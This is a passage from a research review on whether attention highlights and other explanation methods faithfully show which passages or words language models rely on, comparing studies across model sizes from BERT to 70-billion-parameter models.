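| Qwen2.5 7B | World Capital, one passage | 122.7 | 118.0 | 127.9 | 119.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | World Capital, two passages | 182.7 | 180.7 | 184.4 | 177.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fakepedia, one passage | 843.7 | 834.6 | 849.1 | 819.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fakepedia, two passages | 1690.2 | 1688.5 | 1645.8 | 1621.8 |
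| Pythia 6.9B | World Capital, one passage | 113.6 | 114.5 | 96.4 | 104.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | World Capital, two passages | 187.7 | 186.7 | 155.4 | 174.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Fakepedia, one passage | 815.6 | 811.1 | 614.1 | 691.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Fakepedia, two passages | 1683.5 | 1685.4 | 817.8 | 1023.4 |

The scale is unclear, so only comparisons within a row are safe. The measure is defined as an average fall in log-probability, but a fall of 849.1 would make the answer about 10³⁶⁹ times less likely.

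In Qwen2.5 7B, attention has the highest removal score in three of the four rows, while MechLight, the highlight that best reveals the source, has the lowest in three of the four. Sun and colleagues call it surprising that attention fails to reveal the source despite its high removal scores, but those scores are high only in Qwen2.5 7B. In Pythia 6.9B, attention comes last in every row, so it does poorly on both the removal test and the source test. Attention has no consistent advantage in sufficiency in either model.

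Sun later concluded that token highlights do not necessarily reveal which context a model used "despite their high faithfulness". The two kinds of test can give different results without either being wrong, because an answer may depend on words that have nothing to do with its source. For example, if a passage says that Berlin is the capital of Albania, a highlight that always marks "capital" and "Albania" in the question may be faithful without showing whether the model answered from the passage or from memory.

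| The model's answer | Source | Probability with the full text | Probability without the marked words | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Passage | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Tirana | Memory | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The removal test rightly gives this highlight a high score, since the model needs those words to know what the question is. But the highlight is the same in both rows, so it doesn't indicate which source the model used. It is unknown whether this happened in Qwen2.5 7B, but MechLight marked question words in some of its failures, which shows that attention weights can behave this way.

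Removal tests alone therefore cannot justify telling a user that the model took its answer from the highlighted passage. The experiments of Zhao and Shan and of Fayyaz and colleagues have this limitation, because they measured only how much outputs depend on the marked words. Even if removal scores rose with model size, attention highlights might be no better at revealing sources in larger models. Falling scores would not prove that the highlights had become worse at revealing sources, since MechLight had low removal scores in Qwen2.5 7B but the best source accuracy overall. The passage-level test by Liu and colleagues avoids the problem in the Albania example because it removes only passages, not the question.

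### Differences between model sizes

The benchmark includes two sizes of Pythia (2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and two of Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion). Sun and colleagues plot each model's results but give no numbers for the smaller model in either family. They say that accuracy shifts with model scale, but not in which direction or by how much. They report attention's poor source accuracy and position bias for all five models together, not by size. The results therefore fit the claim that last-layer attention highlights are poor throughout this range, but they do not establish a trend with size.

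Even a clear difference between two models from the same family would not show that greater depth has an effect, because both Pythia models have 32 layers of 32 heads, and Qwen2.5 has fewer layers at 7 billion parameters (28) than at 3 billion (36). Model family clearly matters, at least in the removal tests. Qwen2.5 7B and Pythia 6.9B are almost the same size, but with two Fakepedia passages, attention scored 97 per cent as high as the removal highlight in Qwen2.5 and only 49 per cent as high in Pythia.

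### Limits of constructed conflicts

The method works only when each source suggests a different, short answer. When a passage agrees with what the model learned in training, as accurate documents often do, one cannot tell from the answer which of the two the model used. The benchmark also does not cover long answers or questions that require facts from several passages.

Even when a passage is chosen to contradict the model's memory, the answer may not show for certain which of the two the model used. Sun and colleagues discard passages that contain the model's remembered answer, but in their own example, the passage that changes the headquarters to Ankara still describes Newport County as "based in Newport, Wales". A model that answers "Newport" could have copied it from there, and the benchmark would still count the answer as memory.

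Success on such artificial texts may also overstate how well a method works on real documents. *CUB* (2026), a benchmark of techniques for changing how models use supplied text, found inflated results on simple synthetic datasets. It did not test highlights, but MechLight's results may be similarly inflated, since the method was weaker on ConflictQA's longer passages than on single sentences.

The largest model tested has 7 billion parameters, and extending the benchmark to much larger models would require care. Larger models remember more facts, so the passage would contradict what they remember on a different set of questions, and how often they answer from memory rather than from the passage could also change. A fair comparison would use only questions on which the small and large models remember the same answer and both answer from the same source.

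## Interventions on single attention heads and weightings learned from them

MechLight picks one head per text based on that head's contribution to the answer. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, it identified the source of an answer better than a last-layer head did, which suggests that attention weights may stay informative in larger models too, if one reads the right heads. Finding those heads takes experiments, such as disabling heads to see which ones a model needs or fitting a weight for each head to the results of removal tests.

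### Removing heads from a 66-billion-parameter model

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, removed heads from OPT-66B, which has 64 layers of 72 heads, or 4,608 in total. Testing every head separately would have taken too long, so they estimated importance with gradients:

importance of head h = average of |Aₕ · ∂L/∂Aₕ|

Here Aₕ is the head's output and L is the loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct answer's tokens. The product approximates how much the loss would change if the head's output were set to zero. One forward and one backward pass over the examples give this estimate for all heads.

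They then removed heads in steps of 10 per cent, least important first, and measured accuracy on 14 tasks, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70 per cent of the heads were gone, leaving roughly 1,400. Accuracy without worked examples in the prompt rose on two tasks. When feed-forward blocks were removed under the same conditions, average accuracy held only until about 20 per cent of them were gone.

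An average over all heads in OPT-66B would therefore take 70 per cent of its terms from heads that the model barely needs for these tasks. This is a reason to distrust the average, but it could still be right, because a dispensable head can attend to the right words, as the novelty heads in Llama 3.1 70B did.

Bansal and colleagues tested only one model size, so their result cannot show whether the share of dispensable heads grows with size. They suggest that large models of that period may have been undertrained. If so, a better-trained model of the same size might have fewer dispensable heads.

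### Heads that find the answer

Some of the heads that a model needs have attention patterns that are easy to interpret. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They found "correct letter" heads, which attend from the final position to the label of the correct option and raise that letter's logit. The queries and keys of these heads partly encode an option's place in the list. This explained only part of the heads' behaviour when random letters replaced the usual labels.

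A highlight made from these heads would be accurate but not very useful. If the model answers C, the highlight marks the letter C rather than the words that made C the best option, because earlier layers have already moved the information from those words to the letter's position.

Retrieval heads are more useful for highlights because they attend to the content that the model copies. Wenhao Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a short statement in a long unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only by copying from the statement. They scored each head by how often it gave its largest weight to a token of the statement just as the model produced that token. In every model they examined, across four families and six sizes, fewer than 5 per cent of the heads were retrieval heads, which is at most about 50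 in a model with 1,024 heads.

Disabling the retrieval heads made the models miss the statement and invent answers, while disabling other heads at random had little effect. Performance fell less on questions that the models could answer from memory. These experiments support the claim that some heads stay informative at every size tested. They don't show whether the share of retrieval heads rises or falls with size, because the 5 per cent figure is only an upper limit common to all the models.

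### Attribution from a single head

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, based an explanation method on one such head. They paired each of 1,000 factual questions with a passage in which they had changed the answer, for example by placing the Space Needle in New York instead of Seattle. A model that answers "New York" must be copying from the passage.

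To measure a head's importance, they ran the model on an unrelated question and passage, such as one about Big Sur in California, and copied the head's output from that run into the original one. They held all other components at their original values, so the measurement covers only the head's direct effect on the output. The score is

1 − (probability of the original answer after the swap)

averaged over the questions. Swapping about ten heads together was enough to bring the score above 0.95. When the models answered from memory instead, it took more than 30 heads to reach a relatively high score.

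The method uses the important head whose attention within the passage has the lowest entropy, meaning that it concentrates on the fewest tokens. As the model writes each token of its answer, the method finds the span of text that receives this head's highest attention. It then ranks the spans by that attention. The user needs no extra runs of the model.

The published lists contain 14 important heads each for Phi-3, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 13 for Llama 3 70B. That is 1.4 per cent of the heads in Llama 3 8B and 0.25 per cent in Llama 3 70B. The lists depend on where the researchers stopped adding heads, so they do not count all useful heads. But Llama 3 70B has five times as many heads as Llama 3 8B, so an average over all heads dilutes any one of them five times as much. The head chosen in Llama 3 70B is in the 53rd of 80 layers, close to the relative depth at which Qwen3 models seemed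 to read the answer.

Most of the scores appear only in graphs. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a few heads located the answers in the 1,000 test passages accurately, and the chosen head's accuracy stayed stable as passages got longer. The method therefore works at that size, but the published figures do not allow a precise comparison with the 8-billion-parameter model. For two smaller models there are exact F1 scores on HotpotQA, which compare the highlighted text with the known supporting text:

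| Steps of reasoning | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

The method fails on questions where the head has nothing to copy. When the answer had to be "yes" or "no", the F1 score was 0.14. It rose to 0.48 when the model was prompted to include supporting words from the text.

Basu and colleagues also found that deleting the highlighted sentences changed the log-probability of long answers in Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B more than deleting the sentences chosen by competing methods did. Disabling the components important for copying in Llama 3 8B lowered its accuracy on one dataset of altered passages from 0.84 to 0.12, which indicates that the heads matter when the model copies.

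The same head's attention is misleading when the model does not copy. In another set of passages, Basu and colleagues replaced the answer with a dash, so that a passage about the mountain Vinson Massif ended with "Located in —". The model answered from memory, yet the head still attended strongly to the dash. Multiplying the passage's highest attention scores by ten before softmax, in the three most important attention layers, made the model answer from the passage in 92 per cent of such cases. At its normal strength, the head attends to the place where the passage would state the answer whether or not the model uses what is there, so a reader cannot tell from the heatmap alone whether it does.

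### Learning a weight for every head

Instead of choosing one head, researchers can keep them all and learn how much each should count. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, call their version of this AT2. It works as follows:

1. Collect 2,000 texts together with the model's responses, and record how much attention each head gives to each input token while the model writes the response.
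2. For each text, hide a random half of the input tokens, and record the new probability p of the original response. Repeat this 32 times.
3. Give every head h a coefficient θₕ, the same for all texts, and score each token j by Σₕ θₕ · aₕⱼ, where aₕⱼ is the attention that head h gives to it.
4. Add up the scores of the tokens left visible in each experiment. Adjust the coefficients until these totals correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the response, log(p / (1 − p)).
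5. To explain a new response, apply the fixed coefficients to the attention weights from a single run.

The fitting starts with equal coefficients, which is the same as plain averaging, so any improvement over the average must come from weighting some heads more than others.

A small invented case shows what this can change. One head copies answers, and the other mostly attends to the end of the text.

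| Sentence | Copying head | Other head | Average | Score with coefficients 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (contains the answer) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 (last sentence) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Averaging attention over the heads ranks the last sentence first, but weighting the heads by learned coefficients ranks the answer first if removal experiments on other texts have shown that the copying head is the better guide.

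Fitting AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Methods that learn from removals on each new text need at least 32 runs per text for similar accuracy, so they use as many runs as the fit after about 2,000 texts. Once AT2 is fitted, each explanation takes less than half the time of one ordinary run, even if the attention weights have to be recomputed.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Phi-3.5-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They measured how far the log-probability of a response fell when they removed the five top-ranked tokens or sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 did better than averaged attention and gradients on both measures. It matched methods that use many removals per text. They plot these results but don't list the values.

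Averaging did especially badly in Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest of the three models, so poor results from averaging are not limited to large models. The three models come from different families, so no trend with model size can be inferred from them. In Phi-3.5-mini, the heads with the largest coefficients were in the middle layers, while in the other two models they were spread more evenly across the layers.

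### Using the same heads for different tasks

A weighting that researchers fit once is useful only if the same heads matter in new texts. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) doubt that this holds in general. They used attention to find malicious instructions hidden in long texts, and AT2 did worse than their method. They suggest that the important heads may depend on the task. They also point out that attention spreads out when several passages could each lead to the same output, which would weaken a highlight even if it is based on the right heads.

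Bansal and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether the same heads matter for different tasks. The importance rankings of heads in OPT-66B correlated positively for every pair of tasks, but for some pairs the rank correlation was as low as 0.13. One of these pairs was ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, and COPA, which tests commonsense reasoning. Even so, these two tasks shared 71 per cent of their top 30 per cent of heads, compared with the 30 per cent expected by chance. Removing half the heads according to another task's ranking did little harm, but removing 70 per cent according to the ReCoRD ranking sharply reduced accuracy on COPA.

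Within question answering, the heads seem more stable. Basu and colleagues found nearly the same important heads in Llama 3 8B for questions about countries, capitals and languages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 did about as well when fitted to a general collection of instructions as when fitted to the task they tested. Its coefficients also transferred from single tokens to whole sentences. Wang and colleagues may still be right about hidden instructions, because finding such instructions differs from finding the passage that answers a question.

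### Learned weightings in models from 4 to 31 billion parameters

The most detailed figures for weighted and unweighted attention date from November 2026 or later. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose one of several given answers without writing any text. Some were ordinary language models with a suitable prompt. Others, which they call System One models, had extra training for such decisions.

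Their method, also called Jevidence, adapts AT2. It learns from 44,747 questions by removing one passage (usually a sentence, table row or heading) at a time. It uses attention from the last position in the prompt and the average attention from a few positions before it, with separate coefficients. It uses only layers where a position can attend to the whole preceding text.

Human annotators marked the supporting passages for each of the 3,279 questions in the test set. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method ranked a marked passage first. A random ranking does so for 9.9 per cent. Models labelled "tuned" had extra training. In the unweighted columns, the method sums the attention of all the heads it reads.

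| Model | Unweighted, last position | Unweighted, last four positions | AT2 | Jevidence | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 19.7 | 83.1 | 57.1 | 89.0 | 63.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.6 | 80.9 | 41.5 | 88.9 | 62.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B, tuned | 21.7 | 86.5 | 64.4 | 89.4 | 75.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, tuned | 15.6 | 76.4 | 54.9 | 90.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 17.8 | 14.7 | 41.6 | 73.8 | 66.3 |
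| Qwen3.6 27B | 16.2 | 13.5 | 45.3 | 77.9 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, tuned | 64.9 | 45.3 | 76.2 | 88.8 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, tuned | 23.5 | 12.6 | 67.3 | 85.1 | 80.4 |

AT2 and the first unweighted column use the same heads and the same position, so the difference between them comes from the coefficients alone. AT2 was better in all eight models, by 11 to 44 points.

In all four pairs of a smaller and a larger model, both unweighted scores are lower in the larger model, by 1.2 to 41.4 points. Jevidence stays level in one pair, rises in two and falls in one. This is what one would expect if larger models still have informative heads but a plain sum increasingly hides them.

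The pattern is weak evidence about the effect of size, because each family has only two sizes and the two Qwen models belong to different releases. Other choices also affect the scores more than size does. In the untuned Gemma 4 31B, the unweighted score rises from 16.6 to 80.9 when the sum includes three more positions. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, extra training alone raises the last-position score from 17.8 to 64.9.

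The learned weightings are also sensitive to such choices. Averaged over the eight models, most of Jevidence's improvement over AT2 came from reading the positions before the last one, which raised the score from 63.1 to 83.5. On questions about financial reports, the tuned Qwen3.6 27B scored 69.3 when Jevidence read eight earlier positions and 93.5 when it read seven.

Cheng and colleagues fitted Jevidence to 16 more models, for a total of 24 with between under 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. For the full set, they compare it only with leave-one-out and show the results in a graph. Jevidence found marked passages more often than leave-one-out in 20 of the 24 models. The four exceptions are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, which suggests that model family explains the exceptions better than size does.

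### Relevant to the question or a cause of the answer

Agreement with human annotators measures plausibility, so these scores do not show that Jevidence is faithful. Cheng and colleagues say they want passages relevant to the question, not those that influenced the model. The distinction is easy to miss because the method learns from removal effects.

Jevidence usually finds the marked evidence even when the model gets the answer wrong, but the drop from correctly answered questions varies between models. In the untuned Gemma 4 12B, it ranked a marked passage first for 89.9 per cent of correctly answered questions and 85.1 per cent of the others. In the tuned Qwen3.6 27B, the figures were 86.1 and 68.9 per cent. These results leave open whether the highlights are faithful when the answer is wrong. The highlight is correct if the model read the right passage and drew the wrong conclusion from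 it, but it hides the mistake if the model relied on another passage.

A comparison with leave-one-out gives clearer evidence. In Gemma 4 31B, Jevidence ranked a marked passage first for 88.9 per cent of the questions, while leave-one-out did so for 62.9 per cent. Therefore, for at least 26 per cent of the questions, the passage that Jevidence's learned highlight ranked first was not the one whose removal lowered the answer's probability most.

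Leave-one-out causes some of this disagreement because it misses evidence that appears in several passages. Cheng and colleagues grouped the questions to see where the methods differ. On questions where removing a single marked passage lowered the answer's probability by at least 0.05, Jevidence led by only 4.6 points in Gemma 4 31B and 1.2 points in its tuned version. In the remaining groups, it led by 34 to 42 points in the original model and 20 to 30 points in the tuned version. These groups include questions with duplicated evidence, where Jevidence may identify causes better. They also include questions that the model could answer without the document, where marking the relevant passage is plausible but unfaithful.

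Another experiment changes the question to separate evidence that is relevant from evidence that causes the answer. The model reads a financial report and judges whether a proposed figure is correct. Cheng and colleagues replaced the figure with a wrong one or with the letter "x". Jevidence still found the marked evidence almost as often, while leave-one-out found it much less often. Cheng and colleagues present this as robustness, but a model can probably reject "x" as a figure without reading the report. The report's passages may therefore no longer cause the answer, and if they don't, a faithful highlight should change.

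The likely explanation is the same as for Basu and colleagues' single head. Across thousands of training questions, the passages that influence the model are usually the relevant ones, so the fit gives more weight to heads that attend to relevant passages. Those heads still attend to relevant passages even when the passages don't influence the model's output. AT2 has better evidence of faithfulness because Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated it against removal effects on new texts, but they didn't test any model above 8 billion parameters.

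### How much attention explains once experiments choose the heads

Researchers need 64,000 runs with missing text to learn which heads to read, so the attention weights may seem to add nothing to the explanation. The justification for reading those heads does come from the removal experiments, because a head's attention weights don't show whether the model depends on that head, as the novelty heads in Llama 3.1 70B demonstrate. Researchers also have to repeat the experiments for each model, because head 20 in layer 27 of one model has no counterpart in another. For a single important text, it is simpler and more reliable to remove passages from that text.

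The reply is that experiments on old texts cannot identify the important words in a new one. The coefficients are fixed after fitting, so two tokens in a new text can receive different scores only if the heads gave them different amounts of attention. If attention weights were unrelated to removal effects, no set of coefficients would predict those effects in texts outside the training set. AT2 did predict them, even on datasets it had not learned from. The attention weights therefore contain causal information, which the coefficients learned from the experiments extract.

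The reply has a limit, since a head that attends to decisive words could be a good predictor, and receive a large coefficient, without being part of the mechanism that produces the output. In Jevidence, negative coefficients make up 43 to 47 per cent of the total absolute weight, so attention from many heads counts against a passage. The weight is also spread widely, and the 10 per cent of heads with the largest coefficients hold only 27 to 36 per cent of it. The result is an estimate calculated from attention, and users would misread it if they assumed it showed what the model attended to.

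Basu and colleagues' method avoids this problem because their swaps show that the chosen head directly affects copied answers. But the swaps show only what the head does when the model copies, so the head is still misleading when the model answers from memory. Testing learned weightings on texts with a known source would show whether they have the same fault. The test should include cases in which the model ignores a relevant passage, because highlighting the relevant words then differs from highlighting what caused the answer.

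## Evidence on size from other kinds of explanation

People who say that larger models give less faithful explanations often rely on studies of methods other than attention. Some test highlights made with LIME or gradients, and others test explanations the model writes itself. Few of these studies score attention highlights.

### LIME in four sizes of one encoder

Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, tested four sizes of DeBERTaV3, an encoder similar to BERT, with 22 to 304 million parameters. They took 100 texts from each of three datasets. MNLI and e-SNLI ask how two sentences relate, and CoS-e contains commonsense questions with five possible answers. For the last two, human annotators had marked the important words, so the researchers could also measure agreement with people:

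overlap = words that both marked / words that either marked

| Model | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI overlap | e-SNLI comprehensiveness | CoS-e accuracy | CoS-e overlap | CoS-e comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.920 | 0.282 | 0.726 | 0.331 | 0.233 | 0.304 |
| Small | 0.922 | 0.259 | 0.724 | 0.336 | 0.231 | 0.316 |
| Base | 0.931 | 0.254 | 0.764 | 0.359 | 0.235 | 0.356 |
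| Large | 0.932 | 0.256 | 0.778 | 0.378 | 0.230 | 0.391 |

Accuracy rose with model size, but overlap did not. Heyen and colleagues inferred that LIME's highlights reflect the models' decision processes less closely as models grow.

That inference also assumes that a model which answers better relies on words closer to the ones people mark. If a larger model relies on different words, a perfectly faithful highlight will match the words people mark no better than before. The accuracy gains were also too small to affect the overlap much. On e-SNLI, accuracy rose by 1.2 points. Even if overlap had risen from 0 to 1 on every newly correct text and stayed the same on the rest, the average would have risen by only 0.012, less than its standard error of about 0.017.

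Overlap measures plausibility. The study measured faithfulness by comprehensiveness, which was highest in the largest model on all three datasets. The published figures contradict the account by Kamp and colleagues, in which comprehensiveness was the exception. The rise with size is clear only on CoS-e, where it is about three standard errors, and part of it may reflect the larger model's higher confidence. Heyen and colleagues themselves doubt the measure for sentence pairs, because a pair labelled "neutral" often stays neutral when words are removed.

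The study therefore gives no evidence that LIME becomes less faithful as models get larger. It is also weak evidence about attention, because LIME computes its scores by removing words, which helps it on a removal test, while attention weights come from a single run on the intact text.

### Attention in multilingual and monolingual encoders

Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, did include attention. They compared two multilingual encoders, mBERT (167 million parameters) and XLM-R (278 million), with monolingual BERT and RoBERTa models (83 to 126 million). The tests covered 15 tasks in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi.

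Two of the five methods use attention. One takes the last layer's attention weights from the classification token, a special token whose final vector goes to the output layer. The other multiplies those weights by their gradients. The remaining three are input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Each score is divided by the score for a random highlight, so 1 means no better than chance. Higher is better for sufficiency too, unlike in the original definition.

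Averaged over the five methods, XLM-R scored 0.100 lower than the monolingual RoBERTa models on sufficiency and 0.226 lower on comprehensiveness. For XLM-R large, with 550 million parameters, the gaps were 0.186 and 0.197. Zhao and Aletras concluded that the larger a multilingual model is, the less faithful its highlights are compared with those of its monolingual counterpart. But mBERT, which is also larger than the monolingual BERT models, scored 0.072 higher than they did on sufficiency and 0.100 higher on comprehensiveness.

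The next table gives the results for plain attention alone. The last two rows and the comprehensiveness figure in the second row are calculated from the published scores.

| Change of model | What mainly grows | Change in sufficiency | Change in comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual BERT to mBERT | Vocabulary | +0.082 | +0.133 |
| Monolingual RoBERTa to XLM-R | Vocabulary | −0.070 | −0.261 |
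| XLM-R to XLM-R large | Layers, heads and vector length | −0.125 | +0.055 |
| English BERT to BERT-large | Layers, heads and vector length | −0.234 | −0.135 |

The first two rows provide almost no evidence about depth. XLM-R has a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, so its word vectors take up about 192 million of its 278 million parameters. English RoBERTa has 50,000 tokens, whose vectors take up about 38 million of its 125 million parameters. Both models have roughly 86 million parameters left for their 12 layers. Apart from their training data, they differ in how they split text into tokens.

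XLM-R splits 26.1 per cent of English words into pieces, while RoBERTa splits 7.6 per cent. Splitting can be a problem when a highlight is limited to a fixed share of the tokens. For example, Spanish BERT keeps "desagradable" ("unpleasant") whole, but mBERT cuts it into three. In a text of 20 tokens, a 10 per cent highlight can include only two of the three pieces, so a removal test would leave part of the decisive word in place.

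To test this explanation, Zhao and Aletras replaced XLM-R's tokenizer with the French RoBERTa model's and kept XLM-R's Transformer layers. On the French tasks, attention's comprehensiveness rose from 1.087 to 1.394, compared with 1.573 for French RoBERTa. Its sufficiency rose from 1.081 to 1.230, compared with 1.287. The new tokenizer closed about two thirds of the gap without changing the network's depth.

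XLM-R and XLM-R large share a tokenizer and training data, so the third row is a fair comparison of sizes. The results are mixed. Attention's sufficiency fell from 1.17 to 1.04 in the larger model, but its comprehensiveness rose from 1.12 to 1.17. One news-topic dataset accounts for all of the rise and nearly half of the fall.

BERT and BERT-large provide the best evidence for a decline. They have 109 and 340 million parameters, and BERT-large has 24 layers where BERT has 12. These are their average scores on three English datasets:

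| Highlight | Sufficiency, BERT | Sufficiency, BERT-large | Comprehensiveness, BERT | Comprehensiveness, BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.279 | 1.045 | 1.699 | 1.564 |
| Attention × gradient | 1.272 | 1.037 | 1.717 | 1.581 |
| Input × gradient | 1.005 | 1.005 | 1.233 | 1.134 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.127 | 1.158 | 1.694 | 1.731 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.044 | 1.025 | 1.281 | 1.053 |

Attention did at least as well as integrated gradients in the smaller model but worse in BERT-large. This makes attention's decline harder to attribute to the test, because if BERT-large limited every highlight to lower scores, integrated gradients should have declined too, and they improved slightly. The result still rests on three datasets and one pair of models, both encoders, and attention in BERT-large remained well above chance on comprehensiveness. The GPT and OPT models that Zhao and Shan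 tested show no comparable decline, partly because their last-layer highlights rarely beat random ones at any size.

The gap between multilingual and monolingual models nearly vanished when Zhao and Aletras used soft scores like those of Zhao and Shan. For plain attention, the average differences were 0.008 or less. The gap could have come from the fixed highlight lengths in the other tests, which soft scores avoid. But soft comprehensiveness barely distinguished between the methods. In English, it was between 1.17 and 1.22 for every combination of model, dataset and method, so it might also have missed a real difference.

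### Removing attention layers from a trained model

If additional attention layers made explanations less faithful, removing some layers might improve the explanations. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, starting with the layers whose output differed least from their input. They scored highlights from LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both estimate each word's importance from altered copies of the input.

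Faithfulness scores did not follow accuracy. The table shows two cases for LIME, one on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and one on tweet sentiment (TweetEval).

| Attention layers removed | Llama-3 8B, BoolQ: accuracy | Llama-3 8B, BoolQ: comprehensiveness | Qwen-3 8B, TweetEval: accuracy | Qwen-3 8B, TweetEval: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.656 | 0.228 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.675 | 0.227 |
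| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.650 | 0.300 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.624 | 0.173 |
| 12 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.636 | 0.100 |
| 16 | 0.807 | 0.373 | 0.559 | −0.013 |

Removing one layer from Llama-3 hardly changed its accuracy on BoolQ but cut comprehensiveness by more than three quarters. Removing three more layers restored most of the lost comprehensiveness. LIME's comprehensiveness was below its original value in 24 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset after eight removals, and in 34 after sixteen, when accuracy had usually fallen as well.

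Sufficiency, by contrast, fell, which counts as an improvement, in 21 of the 40 combinations after eight removals and in 27 after sixteen. Tropeano and colleagues point out that a less confident model tends to score lower on both measures. Some of the apparent loss of faithfulness may therefore be a loss of confidence. Agreement with human annotators stayed broadly stable.

These results count against the idea that fewer layers make a model easier to explain. They are weaker evidence about small models in general, because a pruned model is a large model with parts missing, and its remaining layers were trained to use the outputs of the removed ones. The pruned model is also not much smaller than the original. Each attention block in Llama-2 7B has four matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, so removing 16 blocks removes about 1.1 billion of the model's 6.7 billion parameters.

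Tropeano and colleagues did not test attention highlights, which could behave differently. Their procedure removes the layers that change the residual stream least. Highlights that average attention over the remaining heads would no longer include weights from those layers, so they might improve even while LIME's scores fall.

### Explanations in words

A self-explanation is a reason the model writes for its answer, either beforehand as step-by-step reasoning or afterwards. An influential early study of the first kind, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023), cut short or altered a model's written reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. Larger models relied less on the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questioned the measure because a model that can solve a problem without written reasoning will give the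 same answer even when that reasoning is changed, so the test may be detecting ability rather than unfaithfulness.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, where the text correctly describes what led to the answer. Lanham and colleagues measured causal faithfulness, but attention highlights are meant to have explanatory faithfulness, since nobody expects the answer to depend on them.

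Siegel and colleagues tested how faithful the explanations from 75 models were. The models came from 13 families and had 500 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. In one case, adding "greyish" before "building" changed Qwen 2.5 72B's label from "neutral" to "entailment", but its explanation didn't mention the word.

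Let t be the share of decisive insertions that a model's explanations mention and f the share of harmless ones. For a single style of explanation, their main score is

(1 + t − f) / 2

A model that mentions 60 per cent of decisive words and 20 per cent of harmless ones scores 0.7. One that repeats the whole question every time mentions all the words of both kinds and scores 0.5, the lowest possible value. The full score combines results from explanations of several requested lengths. It rose with model size within each family, and also with accuracy on the tasks.

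Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found an even steeper trend in ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each model had to edit a text slightly so that the label it gave the text would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with every doubling of size. At that rate, the increase from 1 to 70 billion parameters, about six doublings, adds more than 70 points, so the trend cannot continue much further because the success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

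This test may reward skill at the task more than self-knowledge. A model asked to reverse its verdict on "The film was good" can write "The film was bad", which would change any competent classifier's label. In support of this suspicion, when Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key words first, the edits agreed better with human annotations but changed the models' labels less often.

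A third test asks whether an explanation helps someone else predict the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other language models guess how a model would answer a slightly different question, first without its explanation and then with it:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30 per cent. The 18 models tested had gains of 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. General ability therefore cannot account for everything that self-explanations convey.

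Gains rose steadily with size across the six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend in the closed GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size stops mattering once a model passes a modest level of ability. The companies do not publish the closed models' sizes, so comparisons among them are between product tiers.

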